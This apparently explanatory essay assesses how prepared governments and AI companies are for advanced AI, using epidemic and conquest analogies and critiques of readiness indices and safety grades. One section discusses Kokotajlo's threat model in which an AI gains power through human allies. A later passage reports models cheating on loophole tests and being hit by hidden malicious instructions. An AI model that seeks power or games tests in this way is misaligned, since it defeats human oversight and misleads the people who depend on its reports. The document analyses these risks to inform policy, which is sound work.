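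The early months of COVID-19 are a precedent for reacting too late. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, with 98 known cases outside China. Three weeks later there were only about 1,000. By 11 March, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, the count had passed 37,000. It had doubled roughly every five days since the emergency was declared, though wider testing accounted for some of the increase. Britain did not order people to stay at home until 23 March.

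In an epidemic, officials who wait for visible harm fall further behind than they realise. People who die of the disease typically do so about three weeks after infection. If infections double every five days, they grow about 18-fold in that time, so the deaths that persuade a government to act reflect a much smaller outbreak than the one it now faces.

Some AI trends are also exponential. METR found that the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 89 days. At that rate, it would grow about 17-fold during a year of deliberation. The comparison with epidemics supports acting on early measurements, but it does not show how much harm to expect, because each infection leads directly to others, whereas a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

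Experience with earlier epidemics helped some governments respond to COVID-19 in 2020. Taiwan had suffered from SARS in 2003 and South Korea from MERS in 2015, and both moved quickly to test people and trace their contacts. If that experience is why they did better, the lack of an earlier AI crisis is a reason to expect governments to respond slowly to the first one.

### Conquerors and apes

None of these cases involved an opponent that could plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, looks for a precedent in the early sixteenth century, when small Spanish and Portuguese forces took control of huge regions. He is answering the argument that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike powers to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

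In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo describes how Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about six years.

The conquistadors had better weapons than the people they conquered, but not overwhelmingly better ones. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, notes that their early guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards switched from metal armour to Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A newcomer persuades some people to side with it, wins a battle, and uses its new allies in the next one. An AI could do the same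 with human supporters, and so would not need to defeat everyone at once.

Some readers objected that smallpox did more than strategy to destroy the American empires. The disease did kill many people on all sides during the war against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox played no part in the Portuguese conquests and says that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

Many historians reject the usual account of the Spanish conquests. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a few Spaniards beat vast empires. The books explain events through alliances that people on every side made for their own reasons, and give less weight to technology and disease. One of them, by the archaeologist Alan Covey, gives examples of Incas who captured horses and forced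 Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* also disputes the popular account. According to Publishers Weekly's review, it presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

Carballo (2021) concludes in *Native conquistadors* that the Aztec empire would not have fallen without local allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted it for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs were used to empires that demanded tribute and otherwise left local rulers alone. Spain was beginning to impose much more direct rule, so they misjudged what they would get in return for their help.

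These objections weaken Kokotajlo's lesson that a tiny force can defeat an empire, because the war is poor evidence for it if most of the soldiers were Mesoamericans pursuing their own aims. They strengthen his other lesson, that people may help a newcomer against a familiar enemy and later find that they cannot control it. Carballo's account also shows that a takeover can be stopped if potential allies refuse to join, since Cortés would have failed without the Tlaxcaltecs. Developers can test an AI system for years before deploying it, which the Aztecs could not do with the Spaniards.

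The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a more extreme comparison. Gorillas and humans share an ancestor, but once much more intelligent humans appeared, he told the NZ Herald, it was "game over" for the other apes. Campanella (2024) describes this "gorilla problem" as the fear that people will lose their place to machines as gorillas lost theirs to people.

Other apes' encounter with humans and humans' encounter with advanced AI share a large gap in intelligence. It is less clear whether that gap is what endangered the apes, because humans lived alongside them for hundreds of thousands of years without threatening their survival. The danger came after people had built up farming, guns and global trade over many generations. Greater intelligence may have made those things possible, but only after a very long time. AI systems might need much less time, since they start with human knowledge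 and can copy themselves.

Gorillas also did not design people or choose what people would want, whereas developers do try to choose an AI's goals, so the comparison is strongest if they fail. It also better supports the possibility that humanity loses control than the possibility that it goes extinct. Mountain gorillas have increased to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, but the gorillas had no control over that decision.

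| Case | What it supports | Where it fails | Who uses or rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals struggle to agree on inspections, but can accept limited controls | Models are easy to copy and have many civilian uses | Altman and Guterres use it; Gibbons and Toner reject it; Zaidi and Dafoe use it with caution |
| Asilomar | Scientists can pause their own work | Little money or military rivalry was involved | AI researchers met there in 2017 to write principles for their own field |
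| Ozone treaty | A treaty can start small and become stricter | CFCs had substitutes, and the damage was slow | Sagan used CFCs as an example of a danger discovered late |
| Year 2000 | Successful preparation looks needless afterwards | The cause and date were known | Both doubters and supporters of preparation use it |
| Early 2020 | Waiting for visible harm means acting late | AI test scores do not measure harm | MacAskill uses it in favour of forecasts based on mechanisms |
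| Conquest of the Americas | A newcomer can gain power through local allies | The allies did most of the fighting, and disease helped | Kokotajlo uses it; historians reviewed by Dyck reject the popular version |
| Humans and other apes | The less capable group may lose control of its future | Apes did not design humans | Russell uses it |

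## What it means to be prepared, and for what

Taiwan's experience of SARS may have helped it against another respiratory virus, but it would have been little use in a banking crisis. Similarly, calling a country or company "ready for AI" means little unless we specify what it is ready for.

### Four kinds of readiness

People use the phrase "AI readiness" for at least four different things.

| Kind of readiness | What it means | What would count as evidence |
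|---|---|---|
| Adoption | People and firms can put AI to good use | Fast networks, skilled workers, usable data |
| Protection against a named harm | Society can withstand, for example, a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals | Drills, backups, and staff and money set aside for that harm |
| General resilience | Society can cope with events nobody planned for | Spare capacity, and performance in past surprises |
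| Safety of the AI itself | Systems do what people intend and resist misuse | Tests of the systems and of the safeguards around them |

A country can be ready to adopt AI without being ready to protect people from its harms. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, a great deal of computing power and investors willing to pay for more, but it is poorly prepared for a sudden loss of office jobs. Most states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, and in a typical year fewer than a third of unemployed people receive them. About half of Americans get health insurance through an employer, so many would lose their pay and their insurance together. When claims surged in 2020, outdated state computer systems delayed payments for weeks. Congress raised benefits within about two weeks of the national emergency declaration, so the country can improvise, but it had little in place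 beforehand.

Successful adoption of AI can make it harder to protect people from its effects. If a firm can replace a department with AI agents in a month, its staff and the benefits office may get only a month's notice.

Preparedness is also different from the safety of AI systems. An AI that follows instructions can still put people out of work or help a government spy on them. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they have little control over how safe the systems are, but they can still prepare for what those systems might do.

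### Brundage's warning

In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, one of the "frontier labs" that build the most capable AI models. He had advised its executives and board on readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

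Brundage thought the term AGI was too all-or-nothing. He defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He asked separately whether OpenAI could responsibly look after more powerful systems and whether the world could manage them, partly by regulating companies like OpenAI. His definition mainly covers the safety of AI systems, but it also includes some protection against harm.

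Brundage also distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready. A town with no flood barrier in June is unready for a flood, but it is on track if builders will finish the barrier before the autumn storms. He left open whether the companies and the world were on track, which he thought would depend on regulation, the companies' safety culture and how hard safety turned out to be.

He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, so his judgement deserves weight. But his definition sets no threshold, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a company was ready.

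Brundage's later work has been about how outsiders could check AI companies' safety claims. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent safety audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. He said in an interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". In a paper published with the launch, Brundage (2026) and more than 30 co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 roughly matches the limited outside testing that companies allowed at the time, and level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. The levels measure how far outsiders can trust what a company says about its safety, not how safe it is, so a level 4 audit could show conclusively that a model is dangerous.

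Audits can also mislead. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors would have the same option. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

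Cawley (2026) writes in *No one is prepared for the consequences* that almost two years after Brundage resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also calling for AI development to slow down.

### The response-time test

For a named danger, preparedness comes down to whether people can respond before it is too late:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < warning time

The warning time runs from the first usable sign of the danger until a response would come too late. The other three terms each cover part of the response.

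- **Time to detect** runs from the first usable sign until someone who can respond recognises it. An assessor could plant a known problem in a test system and record how long inspectors take to find it. A regulator that relies on annual reports may learn of a change up to a year late.
- **Time to decide** runs from recognition to a binding decision. Exercises give one estimate and past emergencies another. In 2020, Britain ordered people to stay at home 53 days after the WHO declared an international emergency.
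- **Time to act** runs from the decision until the measure works where it is needed. For a software repair, this might be the time until 95 percent of hospitals have installed it.

Detecting a problem achieves nothing if nobody has the power to decide what to do about it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe, and she wants audits that can change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

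The warning time is the hardest term to measure, because people may only discover the point of no return after passing it. If the danger depends on an ability that grows exponentially, a rough estimate is:

warning time = doubling time × number of doublings between the first sign and the danger

Suppose the first sign is a model that completes ten-hour tasks, and the danger begins with 160-hour tasks, about a month of work. The length of task the model can complete has to double four times before the danger begins. The warning time is 28 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 16 months if each takes four. The same government, needing 20 months to respond, is prepared in the first case but not in the second.

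These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. An assessor who thought the two doubling times equally likely could say only that the government had an even chance of responding in time. That answer is still more useful than "ready" or "not ready", because it shows which estimate to improve.

### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, 64 months later, in August 2026. Negotiating and passing the law took the first 40 months, until it came into force in August 2024, and phasing it in took the other 24.

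The length of task that AI can complete would grow about 65,000-fold in 64 months if it doubled every four months, and roughly 500-fold if it doubled every seven. Both doubling times fall within the range of METR's estimates.

The comparison is only illustrative. The length of the tasks a model can complete does not show how dangerous it is, and a rule that requires companies to test their models does not become obsolete each time the models improve. The 64 months also overstate how long the EU took to respond to general-purpose models, because legislators added most of the rules on them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT came out less than four years before enforcement began. Companies had to follow the rules from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. Most importantly, nobody has identified a point at which these rules would have come too late, so there is no warning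 time to compare with the 64 months.

In this example, deciding and acting took most of the time, so spotting the danger a few months earlier would have made little difference to such a slow response.

### Preparing to respond faster

One strategy is to do as much work as possible before the first sign appears. A legislature can give a regulator standing authority to stop the release of a dangerous model, so that officials need not wait for a new law. Governments can train staff and rehearse with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends changing hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants because they lack formal qualifications, and raising pay for specialists in areas such as information security.

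Countries can also agree on conditional rules in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries give up little by agreeing to such a rule now, and it is easier to accept while its effects are distant. Developers could make similar decisions for their AI systems. If an AI has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the president, its developers should decide beforehand what it does when an order from the president appears to violate the Constitution.

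All this works best with a clear trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing now on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

It would be hard to tell when AI had reached that point, because half of the work could mean half of the hours, half of the tasks or half of the value, and the answer would change as researchers took on new tasks. Anthropic's rating of how much of its research Claude leads is one possible measure, but it rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so a regulator that checked it once a year could miss the trigger by a wide margin. And if AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it does half of the work, a trigger set at that level may come too late.

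Pachocki has proposed a different trigger. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits for their models and not exceed them until researchers reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. He did not specify a first limit or a date.

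Perplexity is a precise number, but Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step before answering. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and that the company's leaders have proposed no way to enforce the limits. A company could therefore formally comply with the limit while its products became much more capable.

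Any trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose a real emergency begins in one month out of a hundred, and the trigger goes off in 90 percent of those months and 5 percent of the others. Over 1,000 months, it would go off 9 times in real emergencies and about 50 times without one, so only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. The first response to an alarm should therefore be limited and easy to reverse, such as sending in inspectors or delaying a release by two weeks, and stronger measures should follow only after someone confirms the danger.

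Standing authority carries a different risk, because an official who can shut down data centres without asking anyone could also use that power against political opponents. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that people may use AI to seize control of a country. Time limits and prompt review by a court would reduce this risk, but would also slow the response somewhat. A plan may also be designed for the wrong danger, and well-trained staff may follow it anyway.

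### Buying time

The other strategy is to lengthen the warning time, either through better tests, which can reveal a danger earlier, or, more controversially, by slowing AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the risks of more powerful ones. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

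His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could help with the other two steps by verifying whether companies were keeping to the agreed limits.

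In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that one proposal would make companies wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

A waiting period would slow fast progress more than slow progress. If a company needs 120 days to build each new generation of models, adding 60 to 90 days would reduce its pace by 33 to 43 percent. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same delay would reduce the pace by 67 to 75 percent. However fast the work became, no company could complete more than about six generations a year. This assumes companies cannot do useful work on the next generation during the wait. In practice they could still use their older models, which would weaken the effect.

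A single company or country can gain only a little time this way. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies alone slowed down by a year or two, they would probably lose their lead over China. Amodei's extra year or two therefore depends on the hardest of his three steps. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists other obstacles, including the companies' desire for profit and President Trump's opposition. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

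Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has slowed down. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to report what they found. Other critics consider the approach too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and he finds the company's safety standards inadequate. The US congressman Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

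*AI 2040* describes a much longer delay. The scenario is by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, including some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In their "Plan A", the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side also accepts that the other could destroy its computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

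The scenario is a recommendation, and its creators do not expect governments to carry it out. They wrote it as a story to test their own policies, because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Writing a story is a good way to find missing steps, but it is less useful for estimating the chance of success, because a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If a plan needs ten things to go right and each has an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten do is about 11 percent.

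Making all research public would go further than the inspections that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Each government would have to believe, for over a decade, that the other had no secret project. They would also have to agree to the deal before either side was sure of winning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the seemingly opposite idea of starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer improvements will remain for AI to find later, so the feedback loop will run out sooner and the fastest period will be less extreme. Suppose AI ability has to double ten times to reach superintelligence. If all ten doublings happen during 2032, each takes about five weeks. If they run from 2029 through 2032, each takes nearly five months. Three doublings of warning about a danger would then give people over 14 months to respond instead of less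 than four.

The obvious objection is that an earlier start uses up three years in which people could have prepared. The plan also fails if there is so much room for better algorithms that the early work barely reduces it, since the explosion would then begin sooner and be just as fast. It would also suit AI companies very well, because they already want to start early. The paper also suggests slower routes, such as compulsory testing before release, which it says would probably need international agreement to be effective.

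Extra time helps only if people use it. If a one-year delay extends the warning time from 24 months to 36, a law that takes 64 months will still come too late. A fixed delay also ends whether or not the work is finished. Pachocki's proposal avoids this by tying the limits to a safety milestone, though a company impatient to continue might then press for an easier one.

The two strategies complement each other. If a response takes 30 months and the warning time is 20 months, cutting six months from the response and gaining six months of warning would be enough, but either change alone would not. Calculating when a measure is worth its cost, as with insurance, then helps to decide how much to spend on each.

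### Dangers nobody has named

The response-time test only works for a named danger, and the worst danger may be missing from every list. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their own list of grand challenges might leave out most of the technologies to come. They argue that if a century's worth of ideas had arrived between 1925 and 1935, even people who tried hard to predict the results would have missed many of them.

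Assessors cannot estimate the warning time for an unknown danger, but they can measure how quickly an institution responds to something it did not expect. They could run exercises without telling participants the subject, and make each as different as possible from the last. One might involve a failure of the payment system, and the next a convincing fake order from a head of government. A ministry that does well only when the event matches one of its plans is not prepared for surprises.

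A run of successes in such exercises is weaker evidence than it seems. A team that passes all ten could still have a failure rate of up to about 26 percent, since a team with that rate would pass ten in a row about 5 percent of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 10 percent would take about 30 straight passes. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of surprise the designers thought of. Assessors can help to correct this by using past surprises, for example by checking how much of a plan from 2019 would have been useful in 2020.

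Some preparations help against many dangers. These include staff whom managers can reassign, money with no fixed purpose, backup systems that work without AI, and officials who can find out quickly what AI companies are building. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a national strategy called "Freedom of Action" that includes several such measures, among them tools for understanding the most advanced AI at home and abroad, expertise in regulation, and technology for verifying agreements countries might make later. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports that the futurist Jerome Glenn wants governments and civil society to improve their monitoring and hold exercises about where AI may be in one, five and ten years.

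Spare capacity is expensive and looks wasteful in quiet years, so governments under pressure to save money tend to cut it. Extra staff and savings help a society recover from a shock, but they would do little against a danger that allowed no recovery. For those dangers, the most useful general preparation may be the ability to stop or delay a new technology while people work out what it does.

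## What readiness indices and scorecards measure

Few governments know how long they would take to respond to a specific AI danger. People who make public claims about preparedness usually cite a readiness index instead, which combines several indicators into one score to rank countries or organisations. The ranking is informative only if the index is valid, meaning that its score measures what it is supposed to measure.

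### How a composite index works

The people who build an index first choose indicators, such as the share of people online or the number of science graduates. They convert these to a common scale, give each one a weight, and combine them into a single score. A common way to scale an indicator x is:

scaled score = (x − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the share of people online runs from 10 percent in the lowest country to 100 percent in the highest, a country at 82 percent scores 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8. This method compares countries with one another, not with what is needed to handle a danger. If the fastest government in the sample would need 40 months to respond to a danger that allows 30, it would get a perfect score of 1 despite responding 10 months too late.

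The weights assigned to an index's components can determine which country ranks first. The table shows two invented countries, each with one score out of 100 for its ability to adopt AI and another for how well it protects people from harm.

| | Adoption | Protection | Overall, equal weights | Overall, adoption 40 percent and protection 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
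| Country B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63 |

Country A leads if adoption counts for more than about 45 percent of the total, and Country B leads otherwise, so changing the weight can reverse their order even when nothing in either country has changed.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength make up fully for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises uneven results. With equal weights, Country A gets √(90 × 40) = 60 and Country B gets √(60 × 65), or about 62.4, so Country B now leads. An ordinary average is reasonable when one thing can replace another, as mobile internet can partly replace cables. It is a poor choice for the steps of an emergency response, because quick detection doesn't help a government that cannot reach a decision.

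### Two indices of the capacity to adopt AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 on its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. The index's methodology note describes four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The overall score is their simple average. Singapore is near the top at 0.80, with Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) close behind, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The IMF published these scores in 2024, and they describe countries as of 2023.

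Simple averages still contain hidden weights. The infrastructure dimension makes up a quarter of the total and has ten indicators, including fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, so each counts for 2.5 percent. Regulation, also a quarter, has only two entries. If each is a single indicator, it counts for 12.5 percent. One of them, a survey of opinions on how well the law adapts to digital business, would then have five times the weight of internet access.

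Some indicators also reflect policy judgements. Countries score higher when individual firms set wages than when national agreements do, on the theory that flexible pay helps firms adopt AI. The IMF acknowledges that collective bargaining could also help by promoting retraining and protecting workers' rights.

The IMF says the index covers readiness to adopt AI and advises against using it to rank countries, partly because many indicators are based on opinions. IndiaAI nevertheless reported that India ranked 72nd. The index includes the share of people with social protection, but this is one of eleven indicators in its dimension and so makes up about 2 percent of the total. The United States can therefore score 0.77 even though its unemployment benefits are poorly suited to a sudden loss of office jobs.

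The other well-known index comes from the British firm Oxford Insights. In its latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank 195 governments using 69 indicators grouped into six "pillars". The United States comes first, followed by France and the United Kingdom. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures more broadly how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". It includes a pillar for resilience, which covers managing the social and economic effects of AI and preparing for new risks to national security.

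The index still mostly measures adoption. Three of the other pillars cover AI infrastructure, public-sector use of AI, and its development and spread in the economy. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall, with 97 out of 100 for public-sector adoption but only 43 for resilience. Kenya ranks 68th, although it scores 71 for resilience. The overall rank could badly mislead anyone who wanted to know which country would cope better with a shock from AI.

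The official ranking evidently does not weight its six pillars equally, since a simple average of the published pillar scores would move Denmark from 11th place to 5th and China from 8th to 12th. Denmark has the highest resilience score, at 90, but scores about 60 for both infrastructure and development.

China's rank is doubtful for other reasons. Iida and colleagues think its true rank is probably higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. China also rose from 23rd to 8th in the year Oxford Insights changed both its research question and its method, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects change in China.

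Ordinary mistakes in an index can be as large as the real differences it is meant to measure. Oxford Insights published the edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January. By then, Context.ph (2026) had reported that the Philippines ranked 49th, with a governance score of 70.84. The corrected version ranks it 43rd, with a governance score of 83.34.

Formal commitments are also easier to count than working institutions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13 national strategies include a commitment to monitor AI risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them.

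### An index of readiness for sentient AI

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) on whether their institutions could respond to a credible claim that some AI systems can feel pleasure or suffering. The other two leave this possibility out. Rost takes no position on how likely it is.

| Category | Weight | Average score out of 100 |
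|---|---|---|
| Research environment | 15 percent | 50 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15 percent | 50 |
| Policy environment | 20 percent | 38 |
| Public discourse | 15 percent | 24 |
| Institutional engagement | 15 percent | 20 |
| Professional readiness | 20 percent | 17 |

The United Kingdom has the highest score, 49 out of 100, which places it in the "partially prepared" band. The next band starts at 60. The UK's score is partly due to a 2022 law on animal sentience, which created a standing committee to examine how government policy affects animals that can feel. A similar body could in principle consider AI.

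Professional readiness measures how well doctors, lawyers, journalists and technology workers could handle such claims. Therapists, for example, already see patients who grieve when a company shuts down or alters an AI companion, and they have little guidance on how to respond. Rost calls this category "universally the weakest". It has the lowest average score, but in 11 of the 31 jurisdictions in his table, including Germany, Australia and India, another category scores lower, usually institutional engagement.

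Rost's organisation, the Harder Problem Project, used language models to produce the first version of the scores. It gave the models a scoring guide and information about each jurisdiction, ran the process several times, and had advisers review the results until the scores stabilised. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model's training data may cover some countries better than others, and its scores may reflect common opinions about a country rather than its actual readiness. Nobody scored the jurisdictions without seeing the models' scores, so the reliability of the final scores is unknown.

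The scores varied considerably between runs. Among the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation averaged 4.4 points, and the Netherlands' scores ranged from 30 to 50. Only 8.6 points separate first place from eighth. Rost sensibly advises readers to rely on the broad bands and treat ranks within a band as indicative, though the Netherlands' scores varied enough to cross a band boundary too.

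The ranking hardly changes when Rost varies the weights moderately, and only a little when he uses a geometric mean. The largest shift is Italy's fall from 24th to 29th. The result therefore does not depend on one arbitrary choice of formula, but the underlying scores could still be wrong. The arithmetic is also flawed. Applying the stated weights to the published category scores gives Sweden 33 points, but the index reports 36.25. Rost attributes such gaps to rounding, but rounding could shift a weighted average by at most half a point, which is too little to explain Sweden's gap.

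He also notes that the scores describe only December 2025, and that measuring readiness for sentient AI might encourage people to believe in it too soon. Some indicators are only loosely related to sentience. China scores fairly well for institutional engagement because it requires ethics committees for AI, but those committees deal with security, economic competitiveness and social stability. The index is therefore stronger evidence that almost nobody has prepared for the possibility of sentient AI than it is for ranking Britain above Japan.

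### Grades for AI companies

The best-known scorecard for companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from documents the companies had published, along with news reports and safety test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. The experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They had no fixed weights to follow, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to a company's own tests. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

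| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

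"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The industry as a whole gets its lowest grades in this area, which supports Brundage's view that no frontier lab is ready.

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, OpenAI would have received 42 separate grades, and raising three of them by one step would have restored the C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is much too large for a few such changes to explain.

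A harder problem is that the experts can grade only the evidence available to them. The institute admits that it cannot easily distinguish a company that does poor safety work from one that does good work and says little about it. It also cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. The four companies that did not answer the survey hold the bottom four places. They may take safety less seriously, or the experts may have had less evidence of their safety work.

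Some indicators measure agreement with the institute as well as safety. The ten information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A company could oppose the statement and still test its models thoroughly.

Mistral was the only graded company to object publicly. It told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. It has a point, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult with an open model. But this difficulty is also a safety problem, and openness does not explain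 why Mistral has no published safety framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored higher.

Published commitments can also change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. A grade based on such a promise would have overstated how likely the company was to pause.

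Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker, launched by the company Gray Swan in December 2026, that covers 17 tests of how models behave. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of the tests for exploiting loopholes, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A single grade for Google would hide the difference between its two models' results. But behavioural tests don't show whether managers would delay a profitable model that failed them.

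### How COVID-19 tested a preparedness index

No AI index has yet been tested against the kind of event it is supposed to prepare people for. The closest comparison is the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries in October 2019, about when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Its six categories covered preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the general risk environment. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

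*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that by June 2020 both were among the countries the virus had hit hardest. New Zealand and Vietnam had done better than their ranks implied. Jamaica and Fiji had almost eliminated the disease, although the index placed them among the least prepared. Taiwan, one of the most successful, was not in the index.

Researchers soon tested whether countries with higher scores on the index had fewer deaths, as they should have if preparedness saved lives. In that case the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, would be negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found r = 0.31 for deaths per million people in the early months of the pandemic, a weak correlation in which countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The correlation was also positive, at r = 0.37, for the Joint External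 Evaluation, a separate assessment that countries carry out with the World Health Organization.

The two assessments agreed closely (r = 0.82). Two indices that count similar things will agree even if neither predicts what happens in an epidemic, so the agreement does not confirm that either is accurate. The same caution applies when several AI indices put the same rich countries at the top.

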